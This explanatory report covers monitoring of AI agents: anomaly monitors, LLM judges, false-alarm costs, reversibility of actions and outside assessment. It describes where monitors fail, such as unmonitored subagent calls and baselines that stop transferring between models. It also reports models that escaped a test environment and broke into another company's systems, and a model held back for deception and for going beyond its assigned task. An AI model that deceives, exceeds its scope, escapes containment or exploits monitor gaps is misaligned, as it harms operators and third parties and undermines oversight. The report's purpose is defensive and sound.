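Telemetry is the set of measurements that each step leaves behind. In the basic version, 32 numbers describe the text of a step, 4 describe how uncertain the model was about its own words, and 7 describe the action, including how long it took and whether it returned an error. The monitor turns them into an alarm as follows:

1. A small neural network, called an echo state network, reads the steps so far and predicts the measurements of the next step. Its internal connections are random and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a conventional recurrent network.
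2. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened. It divides each error by the usual size of that error in healthy runs and squares the result. The largest value in each group of measurements is the group's surprise.
3. Each group has its own CUSUM, which adds up the surprise:

   S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step *t*, standardised against healthy runs, and κ is a small allowance that pulls the total back to zero while the agent is healthy.
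4. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Dubey recorded the highest total in each run of a separate healthy set and chose a value that only 5 percent of those totals exceeded.

Suppose κ is 0.5, the threshold is 8, and a problem raises the surprise to 1.5 at every step. The total then grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 per step and reaches the threshold after eight steps. A memoryless monitor with a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm, because it looks only at the latest step. The proofs that Page's CUSUM is optimal do not apply to this version.

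The separate totals matter more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network did better than the echo state network when Dubey gave it the same three totals. Removing the word-uncertainty measurements from four datasets made practically no difference. Computing the telemetry and scoring a step together take less than a millisecond.

### Which failures the monitor detects

Detection varied greatly between types of failure and between the nine datasets with live agents.

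| Failure | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same actions | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor reliably detects changes in an agent's behavior but often misses cases where the agent is working with bad information. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the content, such as how well a search result matches the query. Detection of content failures rose from 27 to 58 percent, with most of the improvement in cases where the corruption was visible in the text.

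Monitors cannot detect a wrong but plausible value, such as a price of 1999 instead of 19.99, from telemetry alone. Every monitor that relied on the surprise at each step also missed gradual goal drift, because each step looked much like the one before.

The monitor's detection rate varied similarly by type of failure on ATBench, an outside safety benchmark. It detected 31 percent of unsafe runs overall. It caught 51 percent of runs where the agent used more access than it needed, but only 4 percent of runs where the agent gave inaccurate information.

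### How many steps remain after a failure begins

Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a memoryless detector that measures how far the latest step lies from the average healthy step. Of 1,002 deliberately caused failures, the monitor caught 645, the memoryless detector caught 429, and both missed 300. The difference between the two depended on how long the run continued after the failure began.

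| Steps remaining | Advantage of accumulating evidence |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Dubey also applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of runs in which teams of agents worked on mathematics, programming and research questions. Of the 771 failed runs, 61 percent ended within three steps of the decisive error, which left very little time to raise an alarm. When allowed false alarms in up to 5 percent of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8 percent of the failures. If it reached that limit, an alarm was about as likely in a healthy run as in a failed one, so it provided no evidence of failure.

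The monitor did much better on the 53 failures with at least nine steps remaining, catching 51 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the memoryless detector. These failures were only 7 percent of the total but accounted for roughly 27 of the monitor's 37 detections.

The monitor's scores were also more informative than its alarms. Scores are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor reached 0.745 on AFTraj-2K. Failed runs tended to score higher than healthy ones, but rarely high enough to pass a threshold that nearly all healthy runs stay below. An operator could still use the scores to decide which finished runs to review first.

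Failures came late in other data too. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models reread failed runs from five benchmarks and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. On average, the first highly relevant turn came after 59 to 84 percent of the run, depending on the benchmark. A human check of 50 runs found the same pattern. At those percentages, a ten-step run would have only two to four steps left, while a 1,000-step migration would have 160 to 410. The lack of time may therefore partly reflect how short the benchmark runs are.

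### A new agent needs a new baseline

Dubey moved a monitor from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B and kept the tasks and tools the same. The monitor then raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

The monitor also did badly on failures that Dubey had not caused. In 30 runs with the model's output set to be more random, the agents failed 11 times. Three of these failures involved made-up counts, and the monitor caught one of the three. Overall, it tended to give failed runs lower scores than healthy ones, with AUROC values between 0.31 and 0.42. Even after calibration at the same randomness setting, it raised false alarms on 36 percent of healthy runs.

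In seven of the 11 failures, the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program that checked for an empty or unfinished last step found all seven, with no false alarms. Dubey then planned a larger test of made-up figures, but 55 new runs produced only two, fewer than the planned minimum of ten, so Dubey makes no claim about detecting them. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they give reason to suspect that the results for deliberately caused failures are optimistic.

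### Deterministic checks and a second attempt

Some of Dubey's tasks ask for a total, which a program can check by recomputing it from the tool results the agent received. A second check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. The table compares these checks with the monitor on the same runs.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Running monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
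| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs on new tasks is a fairer test. On those runs, recomputing the total caught 54 percent of failures, and both checks together caught 93 percent, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. By the zero-failure formula, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent.

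The comparison favours the checks because the tasks have answers that a program can verify. The recomputed total also needs the agent's final answer, so it works like a commit check on that answer and gives no warning during the run. Another of Dubey's checks works during the run by testing whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It caught 46 percent of the runs with corrupted tool results and had no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. Its alarms nearly always came within one step.

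Dubey then tried to repair 55 failed runs by rolling each back to its last fact-gathering step. One version gave the agent no new information, to account for second attempts that succeed by luck.

| What the agent received | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a second attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to recheck its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check and the values found | 36% |
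| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

Only the 45 percent result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tested. Supplying values did not help, although 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, the best version raised the success rate from 52 to 73 percent and used about one extra model call per run.

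This repair broke no correct runs, because the checks never flagged one. If the monitor had triggered it instead, about one in six healthy runs would have restarted from an earlier step. In a smaller test of repairs after monitor alarms, a second attempt fixed four of five cases of goal drift. A second attempt did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool failed again. The alarm also stopped endless loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

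### A decline that begins at the first turn

Dubey could collect healthy runs to learn from, but Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, examined a case where normal operation was itself deteriorating. Three models held 100-turn conversations in which they had to track something that changed every turn, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn ended with a question that had one exact answer.

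When the full conversation history was available, accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. It fell even in conversations whose questions never became harder. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 65 to 71 percent between turns 21 and 100.

Some conversations contained planned increases in difficulty for detectors to find. Conversations of constant difficulty served as the baseline, but accuracy collapsed in those too, starting at the first turn, so a detector calibrated on them would treat the collapse as normal. When detectors tracked accuracy itself, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5 percent limit on false alarms. Detectors that tracked other measures caught at most 11 percent of the planned increases within 33 turns. In a separate replay of shorter tasks, the best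 detector caught 6.7 percent of the changes.

Several of these measures don't require the correct answer, which makes them attractive for live monitoring, but they were misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has accepted a wrong balance can reason from it consistently. The price error is also consistent, because the faulty script repeats it in every batch.

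Supplying the correct summaries removed the collapse and left only the planned changes. Even then, a CUSUM run on the model's true accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. One reason was that its design prevented any alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34. A detector that Şenol designed afterwards caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama, but with a threshold set on GPT-4o-mini, it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations. This agrees with Dubey's finding that thresholds do not transfer between models.

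A single conversation also provides little data. For a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that it can find:

smallest drop ≈ (1.645 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √(*mW*)

Here *W* is the number of turns in the average, *m* is the number of conversations, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80 percent and the test averages 20 turns, it can detect a drop of about 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 points with six, and 5 points with 18. These figures are for one test at a fixed time. Testing at every turn from 34 to 100 raises them to 38, 15 and 9 points. Pooling conversations can therefore help detect a decline that affects many runs, but it does little to help detect a single migration that has gone wrong.

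The collapse may not be the same size in current agents, because the models tested were relatively weak. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, answered even the hardest questions too accurately for the experiment. But the problem with the baseline would affect any agent that starts to decline immediately. The shop could reduce the risk of such a decline by storing the migration's state in a verified table that the agent consults at each step.

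### Monitors trained on failed runs

A monitor can learn more if the operator has recordings of failures. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 62,227 recorded runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agents and 39 models. The only label on each run was its final result. To train a monitor to predict failure up to three steps ahead, they labelled the last four steps of every failed run as risky and all other steps as safe. To train one to predict failure any number of steps ahead, they labelled every step of a failed run as risky. A small recurrent network then learned to estimate the risk from the actions and tool results so far, without calling a language model during the run.

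The table shows results for both versions, with thresholds calibrated to give false alarms on at most 10 percent of successful runs. The last column is an average over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, three steps / no limit | False alarms | Share of the run remaining at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, websites | 51% / 66% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 40% |
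| τ²-Bench, customer service | 99.7% / 88% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 55% |
| SkillsBench, varied tasks | 74% / 70% | 9% / 10% | 6% / 56% |
| TerminalBench, command line | 96% / 88% | 10% / 11% | 22% / 62% |

Looking further ahead gave much earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on three of the four benchmarks. The share of failures caught can be misleading without the timing of the warnings. One simple anomaly detector caught every failure on three benchmarks, but on average only 4 to 8 percent of the run was left when it did.

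These results look far better than Dubey's 4.8 percent on AFTraj-2K, but the false-alarm budget was twice as large and the monitor was trained on many failures. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so some early alarms may occur because agents usually fail at that task, rather than because the agent has made a mistake. E-valuator's alarms after the first action have the same problem. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well the monitor works on new tasks or new agents.

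Like Kumar and colleagues, they measured the time left before the end of the run, not the detection delay. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, using language models that get stuck repeating themselves. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC but could not warn before the repetition began. Among trained monitors with nearly equal AUROC, one flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition as the others.

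Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a monitor to find the step where a run goes wrong. They built a dataset, AFTraj-2K, partly by inserting errors into successful runs and partly by using several language models to locate the errors in runs that failed naturally. The monitor is a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of excerpts that were identical except that one stopped just before the decisive error and the other just after it. After each step of a live run, the monitor reads everything so far and decides whether to raise an alarm.

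In tests, AgentForesight raised false alarms on 2.4 percent of healthy runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5 percent of failed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, identified the exact step in 54 percent of failed runs but raised false alarms on 43.2 percent of healthy ones.

Dubey's monitor did far worse than AgentForesight on runs from the same collection, although the two studies did not use exactly the same subset. This is probably because AgentForesight can detect a false deduction from its meaning as soon as it appears, while Dubey's monitor can detect it only after the agent's behaviour changes. However, AgentForesight needs a language-model call at every step. Its false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice, because Zhang and colleagues kept only very clean healthy runs, with no invalid tool calls, and ordinary successful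 runs often contain mistakes that the agent later corrects.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. Their dataset marks the point of giving up as the decisive step, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on some parts of the dataset. For failures like these, a detection delay measured from the marked step means little.

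### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also judge the run. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts, and it caught 55 percent of failures, with false alarms in 5 percent of healthy cases. It recognised all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 percent of the cases with corrupted tool results. The statistical monitor caught all the cases with corrupted tool results on the same dataset, so the two could complement each other.

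To save money, an operator could call the judge only when the monitor flags something suspicious. In Dubey's simulation, this used 6 percent as many calls as judging every step, but achieved only 43 percent as much detection. An earlier version of the simulation put the detection figure at 82 percent because it assumed a much better judge than the one Dubey later measured.

Judges also have trouble with finished runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges with five kinds of prompt on customer-service runs, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges tended to accept confident claims, such as that a refund had gone through, even when the database contained no refund. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a judge labeled 99 percent of runs as failures, with an AUROC of 0.433, slightly worse than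 guessing.

Judges were more capable in a study by Baidya and colleagues, who chose the best of three frontier models for each benchmark, tuned its prompt and calibrated its estimates. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the judge's best accuracy was 96.6 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for a small trained monitor. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, the two were practically equal. The trained monitor did better on all five benchmarks when the score also rewarded early alarms.

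Better models and prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The kind of failure probably matters too, as it did in Park and Choi's experiment. The text of a run shows that an agent keeps searching the same rooms, but not whether a refund exists. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier research showing that access to the agent's reasoning can also make a large difference.

In Baidya and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents per decision, 1,103 to 3,749 times as much as the small monitor. At those prices, judging every step of the migration with GPT-5.2 would cost $10 to $30, and probably more because the history would be longer. The small monitor would cost less than three cents for the whole migration.

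### Alarms when failures are rare

Most of these tests contain many failures, whereas a shop would only deploy an agent that usually succeeds. Naagarajan and Streif calculated how a lower failure rate would affect the alarms of their monitor, which reads the model's internal activations and had an AUROC of 0.787. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5 percent of runs failed, and only 6 percent would be correct if 1 percent failed. They therefore recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs a person should review first.

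## When one check is enough and when monitoring pays

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having if a missed failure costs far more than a wasted inspection. A team using an agent for a migration can decide by comparing the migration's expected cost with and without a monitor.

### The cost of a run with and without a monitor

For a lasting failure such as the price error, the two costs are:

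cost without a monitor = failed steps × cost per failed step

cost with a monitor = failed steps before the alarm × cost per failed step + false alarms × cost per false alarm + all steps × running cost per step

A failed step is any step after the failure has begun. All the numbers in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose a lasting failure has a hazard *h* of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, at every step. By the hazard formula, it begins at some point in 39 percent of 1,000-step migrations, and without a monitor it continues to the end. Adding up the probability, at each step, that the failure has already begun gives the average number of failed steps:

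average failed steps = Σ (1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ), for *t* from 1 to *T*

For 1,000 steps, this is about 213. Now suppose a monitor detects the failure 21 steps after it begins and raises one false alarm per 1,000 healthy steps. The delay formula gives these values for the flag in the earlier example. If the shop stops the run when the monitor detects the failure, the average falls to about 8 failed steps, because 39 percent of runs have 21 failed steps each and the rest have none. A run has about 787 healthy steps on average, so the monitor raises about 0.8 false alarms per run.

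Suppose it costs €2 to redo a batch, €100 to have someone inspect a false alarm, and one cent per step to run the monitor. The table assumes that every delay is exactly 21 steps.

| Run length | Failed steps, no monitor | Failed steps, with monitor | False alarms | Cost, no monitor | Cost, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | €0.21 | €2.40 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | €5 | €13 |
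| 250 | 15 | 2.4 | 0.2 | €30 | €31 |
| 1,000 | 213 | 8 | 0.8 | €427 | €105 |

As long as failures are rare, the average number of failed steps grows roughly with the square of the run length, because a longer run gives failures more chances to begin and each failure more time to continue. False alarms and running costs grow only in proportion to the length. With these costs, the monitor breaks even for runs of just over 250 steps.

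In a 20-step run, even a perfect monitor could save only 21 cents. The failure begins in 1 percent of these runs, usually with about ten steps left. Based on the earlier calculation, the detector has a 16 percent chance of raising an alarm within ten steps.

A stricter threshold would suit the long migration better. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about seven steps of delay. The delay adds about €5 in failed steps, but having fewer false alarms saves about €71 in inspections, so the total cost falls from €105 to €40. The break-even length also falls, to below 100 steps.

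The right threshold depends on how reliable the agent is. If careful testing lets the shop choose an agent with a hazard ten times lower, the average run without a monitor drops to 25 failed steps, which cost €49. The original monitor would then cost €110 per run, more than it could save. The stricter one would cost about €22 and still pay for itself.

Real monitors also miss failures. At the original settings, a monitor must catch more than about 22 percent of lasting failures to be worth using in a 1,000-step run. Dubey's monitor caught 64 percent of the deliberately caused failures but only 4.8 percent of the failures in AFTraj-2K, where most runs ended soon after the decisive error.

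The cost per failed step may also change during a run. The €2 covers redoing a batch, but once the shop switches to the new tables at step 940, customers can buy at the wrong prices. Comparing the old and new tables just before the switch prevents the most expensive part of the harm, so the monitor can then save only the work wasted on bad batches.

### When most alarms are false

In the cost example, 39 percent of unwatched migrations fail. An agent that fails that often would not pass a sensible check, so suppose instead that 1 run in 1,000 is bad. A monitor catches 90 percent of bad runs and raises false alarms on 5 percent of healthy ones. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

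| Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 healthy | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are correct. Catching all 100 bad runs would raise this to 2.0 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 1,100 healthy runs.

People tend to overlook how rare a problem is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. For his example, he assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. At that rate, only 2 in 100,000 records come from an intrusion.

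| False alarms per harmless record | Intrusive records detected | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Axelsson doubted that even detectors based on written rules could keep false alarms down to 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. For agents, per-step figures can make this problem hard to see. A monitor that raises false alarms on 5 percent of healthy 1,000-step runs averages only about one per 20,000 steps, but if far fewer than 5 percent of runs are bad, most of its alarms will be false.

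Monitoring can still pay when nearly all alarms are false. If each inspection costs €100, inspecting all 5,085 alarms costs about €509,000. If a bad run costs €100,000 and inspection always prevents the damage, the 90 correct alarms save €9 million. If a bad run costs €1,000, those alarms save only €90,000, and the shop would do better without the monitor. Monitoring breaks even when a bad run costs about €5,650.

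This calculation assumes that inspectors take the 5,000th alarm as seriously as the first. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore alarms that were usually wrong, even if the officer had time to investigate them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms.

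Another option is to run a second, more precise check after each alarm, as a phone does when it asks for a PIN. Suppose this check confirms 90 percent of the bad runs it examines and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the healthy ones. It would confirm 81 of the 90 bad runs and about 50 of the 4,995 healthy ones, so 62 percent of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If an unusual database causes both to make the same mistake, the second check adds much less.

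### From an alarm to less harm

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. *R-BED* expresses this as a product of three probabilities:

remaining harm = harm without monitoring × (1 − *d* × *t* × *c*)

Here *d* is the probability that the monitor detects a failure, *t* is the probability that the response to a detected failure comes in time, and *c* is the probability that a timely response contains the failure.

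Kekatos and colleagues' rules raised an alarm early enough in 52 percent of the replayed attacks, so *d* × *t* = 0.52. If an automatic halt always contained the attack, roughly half of the harm would remain. If a person had to respond and did so in time for only half of these alarms, about three quarters would remain.

The formula assumes that the failures a monitor catches are as likely to cause harm as the ones it misses. If the monitor mostly catches harmless failures, the formula underestimates the remaining harm. This could easily happen with Dubey's monitor, which detects endless loops well but misses plausible but wrong prices. Containing a failure also doesn't mean the agent finishes its task, since Dubey's best repair method recovered only 45 percent of failed runs.

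Averages can also hide a shortage of staff. Suppose a supplier can inspect three migrations a day, which is normally enough, but a tool update makes twenty go wrong in one morning. The monitor may detect all twenty, but most will keep doing damage unless it can pause them automatically. *R-BED* recommends planning for such bursts, and for failures of the monitoring system itself, because monitoring can lower the average loss without reducing the loss on the worst day.

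### Run length, stability and reversibility

These calculations suggest a rough way to choose a safeguard.

| Length of run | Agent and environment | Kind of failure | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Stable | Reversible | One-time check |
| Short | Often changing | Reversible | One-time check after each important change, with reviews of some finished runs |
| Long | Stable | Reversible and lasting | Full-length rehearsals and a running monitor |
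| Long | Often changing | Reversible and lasting | The same, with a new baseline after each important change |
| Long | Either | Reversible and isolated | Full-length rehearsals and a check of the finished work |
| Any | Either | Irreversible in one step | Commit check or narrower access |

A run is short if it usually ends before the monitor can detect a problem and someone can respond. A 20-step run is short for a monitor with a 21-step delay, but it may be long enough for a check that detects a malformed tool result within one step.

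An update can make both the old test results and the monitor's baseline wrong, as it did when Dubey moved a monitor to another model. A check that compares order totals in the database does not depend on the agent's usual behavior, so it can stay in place when the shop changes models.

To judge reversibility, the shop has to look at individual actions. *R-BED* divides them into four classes, which the migration can illustrate:

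| Class | Effect of the action | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No external effect | Reading the old tables |
| R1 | Automatically reversible | Writing a batch to the new tables, if a program can remove it |
| R2 | Reversible only with effort or compensation | Switching to the new tables, if customers then order at wrong prices |
| R3 | Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of the customer addresses |

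The class depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a table is R3 without a backup but may be R1 with a recent, tested one.

### Harm done in a single step

A monitor that detects the lost table even one step later prevents none of the loss. In the formula from *R-BED*, *d* is 1 but *t* is 0, so all the harm remains.

A one-time check can show that such a deletion is rare, but even at a rate of 1 percent, the chance of losing at least one table in 100 migrations is 63 percent. An operator might accept this risk of spoiling a batch, but not of losing the only copy of its customer records.

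A commit check can stop the deletion before it takes effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google design in which a program compares each proposed action with written rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

They also recommend giving agents only the tools, permissions, login details, data and computing power that a task requires. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists narrow permissions and isolated environments among the safeguards for agents that use tools. If the migration agent has no permission to delete tables, the shop doesn't need to estimate how often it would wrongly delete one. But someone else then has to delete the temporary tables.

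The shop can also make an irreversible step reversible. The agent could mark the old tables for deletion, and a separate program could delete them thirty days later. The shop would then have a month to find a mistake through a slow monitor or a customer complaint. This works for data the shop controls, but not for a payment or an email to a customer.

Requiring human approval for each dangerous action is safe only if the reviewer notices the bad ones. *R-BED* therefore gives no credit for human review until someone has tested it by inserting deliberate errors into a realistic workload. A reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless deletions faces the same problem as Axelsson's security officer. The shop can help by requiring approval only for R3 actions and showing the reviewer whether a backup exists.

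### Deciding when to test again

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite assessment cannot establish a limit on the later failures of a system that behaves well until it has been certified. In a live trial, monitoring that could revoke an agent's permission to continue cut violations from an average of 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, but it also reduced the number of tasks carried out from 24.00 to 12.21.

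Most practical proposals combine a check before deployment with some later observation. Running every test continuously would be wasteful, so an operator has to decide which changes make the old results unreliable. *R-BED* proposes a register that lists the parts of the system on which each test result depends, such as the model, the prompt, the tools and the permissions. When one of these parts changes, the response depends on the size of the change and how much the result relies on that part:

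| How much the result relies on the part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| To some extent | No action | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No action | No action | Review |

If the shop replaced the agent's model, the fifty rehearsals would no longer count as evidence. After a minor prompt change, the shop would repeat the rehearsals but could keep using the agent in the meantime, up to a stated deadline. The register does not account for many tiny changes adding up to a large one, so the operator also needs a limit on the cumulative change.

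*R-BED* bases the amount of monitoring on the possible harm, the strength of the safeguards, the age of the evidence and whether harm could occur before detection. In the highest of its four tiers, the operator checks warning signals daily, has a person review them weekly, retests safeguards monthly and renews the agent's authorisation at least every 90 days. In the lowest tier, the operator only needs to check the signals monthly and retest annually. These intervals are illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether the scheme reduces harm.

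### Continuous and periodic outside assessment

An operator may overlook weaknesses in its own monitoring, or have reasons not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with access similar to that of employees. They would test, among other things, whether the company's monitors work and whether anyone responds to the alarms, but they would not watch every step of every agent.

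In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The assessment found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left calls unmonitored when they came from subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. A false-alarm rate measured only on monitored calls would not have revealed this gap.

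Later in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which internal OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Outside assessment on this scale makes sense for a company whose agents could cause very large losses, but not for an online shop.

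Charnock and colleagues compare several schedules:

| Schedule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | No gaps, and evaluators can follow up on repairs | Needs permanent staff, who may become too close to the company |
| Periodic | Easy to plan and compare over time | Misses changes between visits, and the company can prepare |
| After certain events | Directs effort to important changes | Relies on the company to report them, sometimes after harm has occurred |
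| Unannounced | Shows normal working conditions | Difficult to arrange access and staff |

They favour continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitors. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, they recommend periodic visits, with extra visits after serious incidents or important changes. They accept that periodic visits could be enough where systems change slowly, but expect few such cases among leading AI developers.

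The argument for continuous access is convincing where a weakness could appear and cause harm between visits, but nobody has yet measured whether permanent evaluators prevent more incidents than frequent visits would. The two assessments so far were short and narrow. They show that this kind of access is possible and can reveal problems, but not how often it is needed. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access.

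Other industries use permanent inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant. American slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, a requirement that is closer to a commit check.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system, as Singh notes. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST also calls for monitoring after deployment, along with plans for responding to incidents and retiring systems. Neither document sets a maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate, so an organisation could follow both and still detect the price error only after the switch.

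US banking guidance on model risk has long included both validation before use and ongoing monitoring. According to *R-BED*, federal agencies replaced the main guidance document in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore cannot rely on the new version to decide how closely to monitor an agent.

Some rules for developers of the most advanced models require outside checks. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They also cite SB 315, an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. An annual audit can reveal that a company has no working monitor, but it happens too rarely to stop an individual run.

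### A check that stopped a release

A check before release can be very valuable when it finds a problem. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back for directions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

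Cancelling the release kept the model's problems away from customers. If OpenAI had relied only on runtime monitoring, it would have released the model first and then had to deal with alarms in many separate runs. Testing before release works best for frequent problems, which are likely to appear within a few dozen runs.

The decision shows that a check can stop a model that fails it, but it provides little evidence about how safe a model is after passing. A release check also comes too late to prevent harm while a company is testing or using a model internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal, and better isolation of the test environment would have been more useful than any release check.
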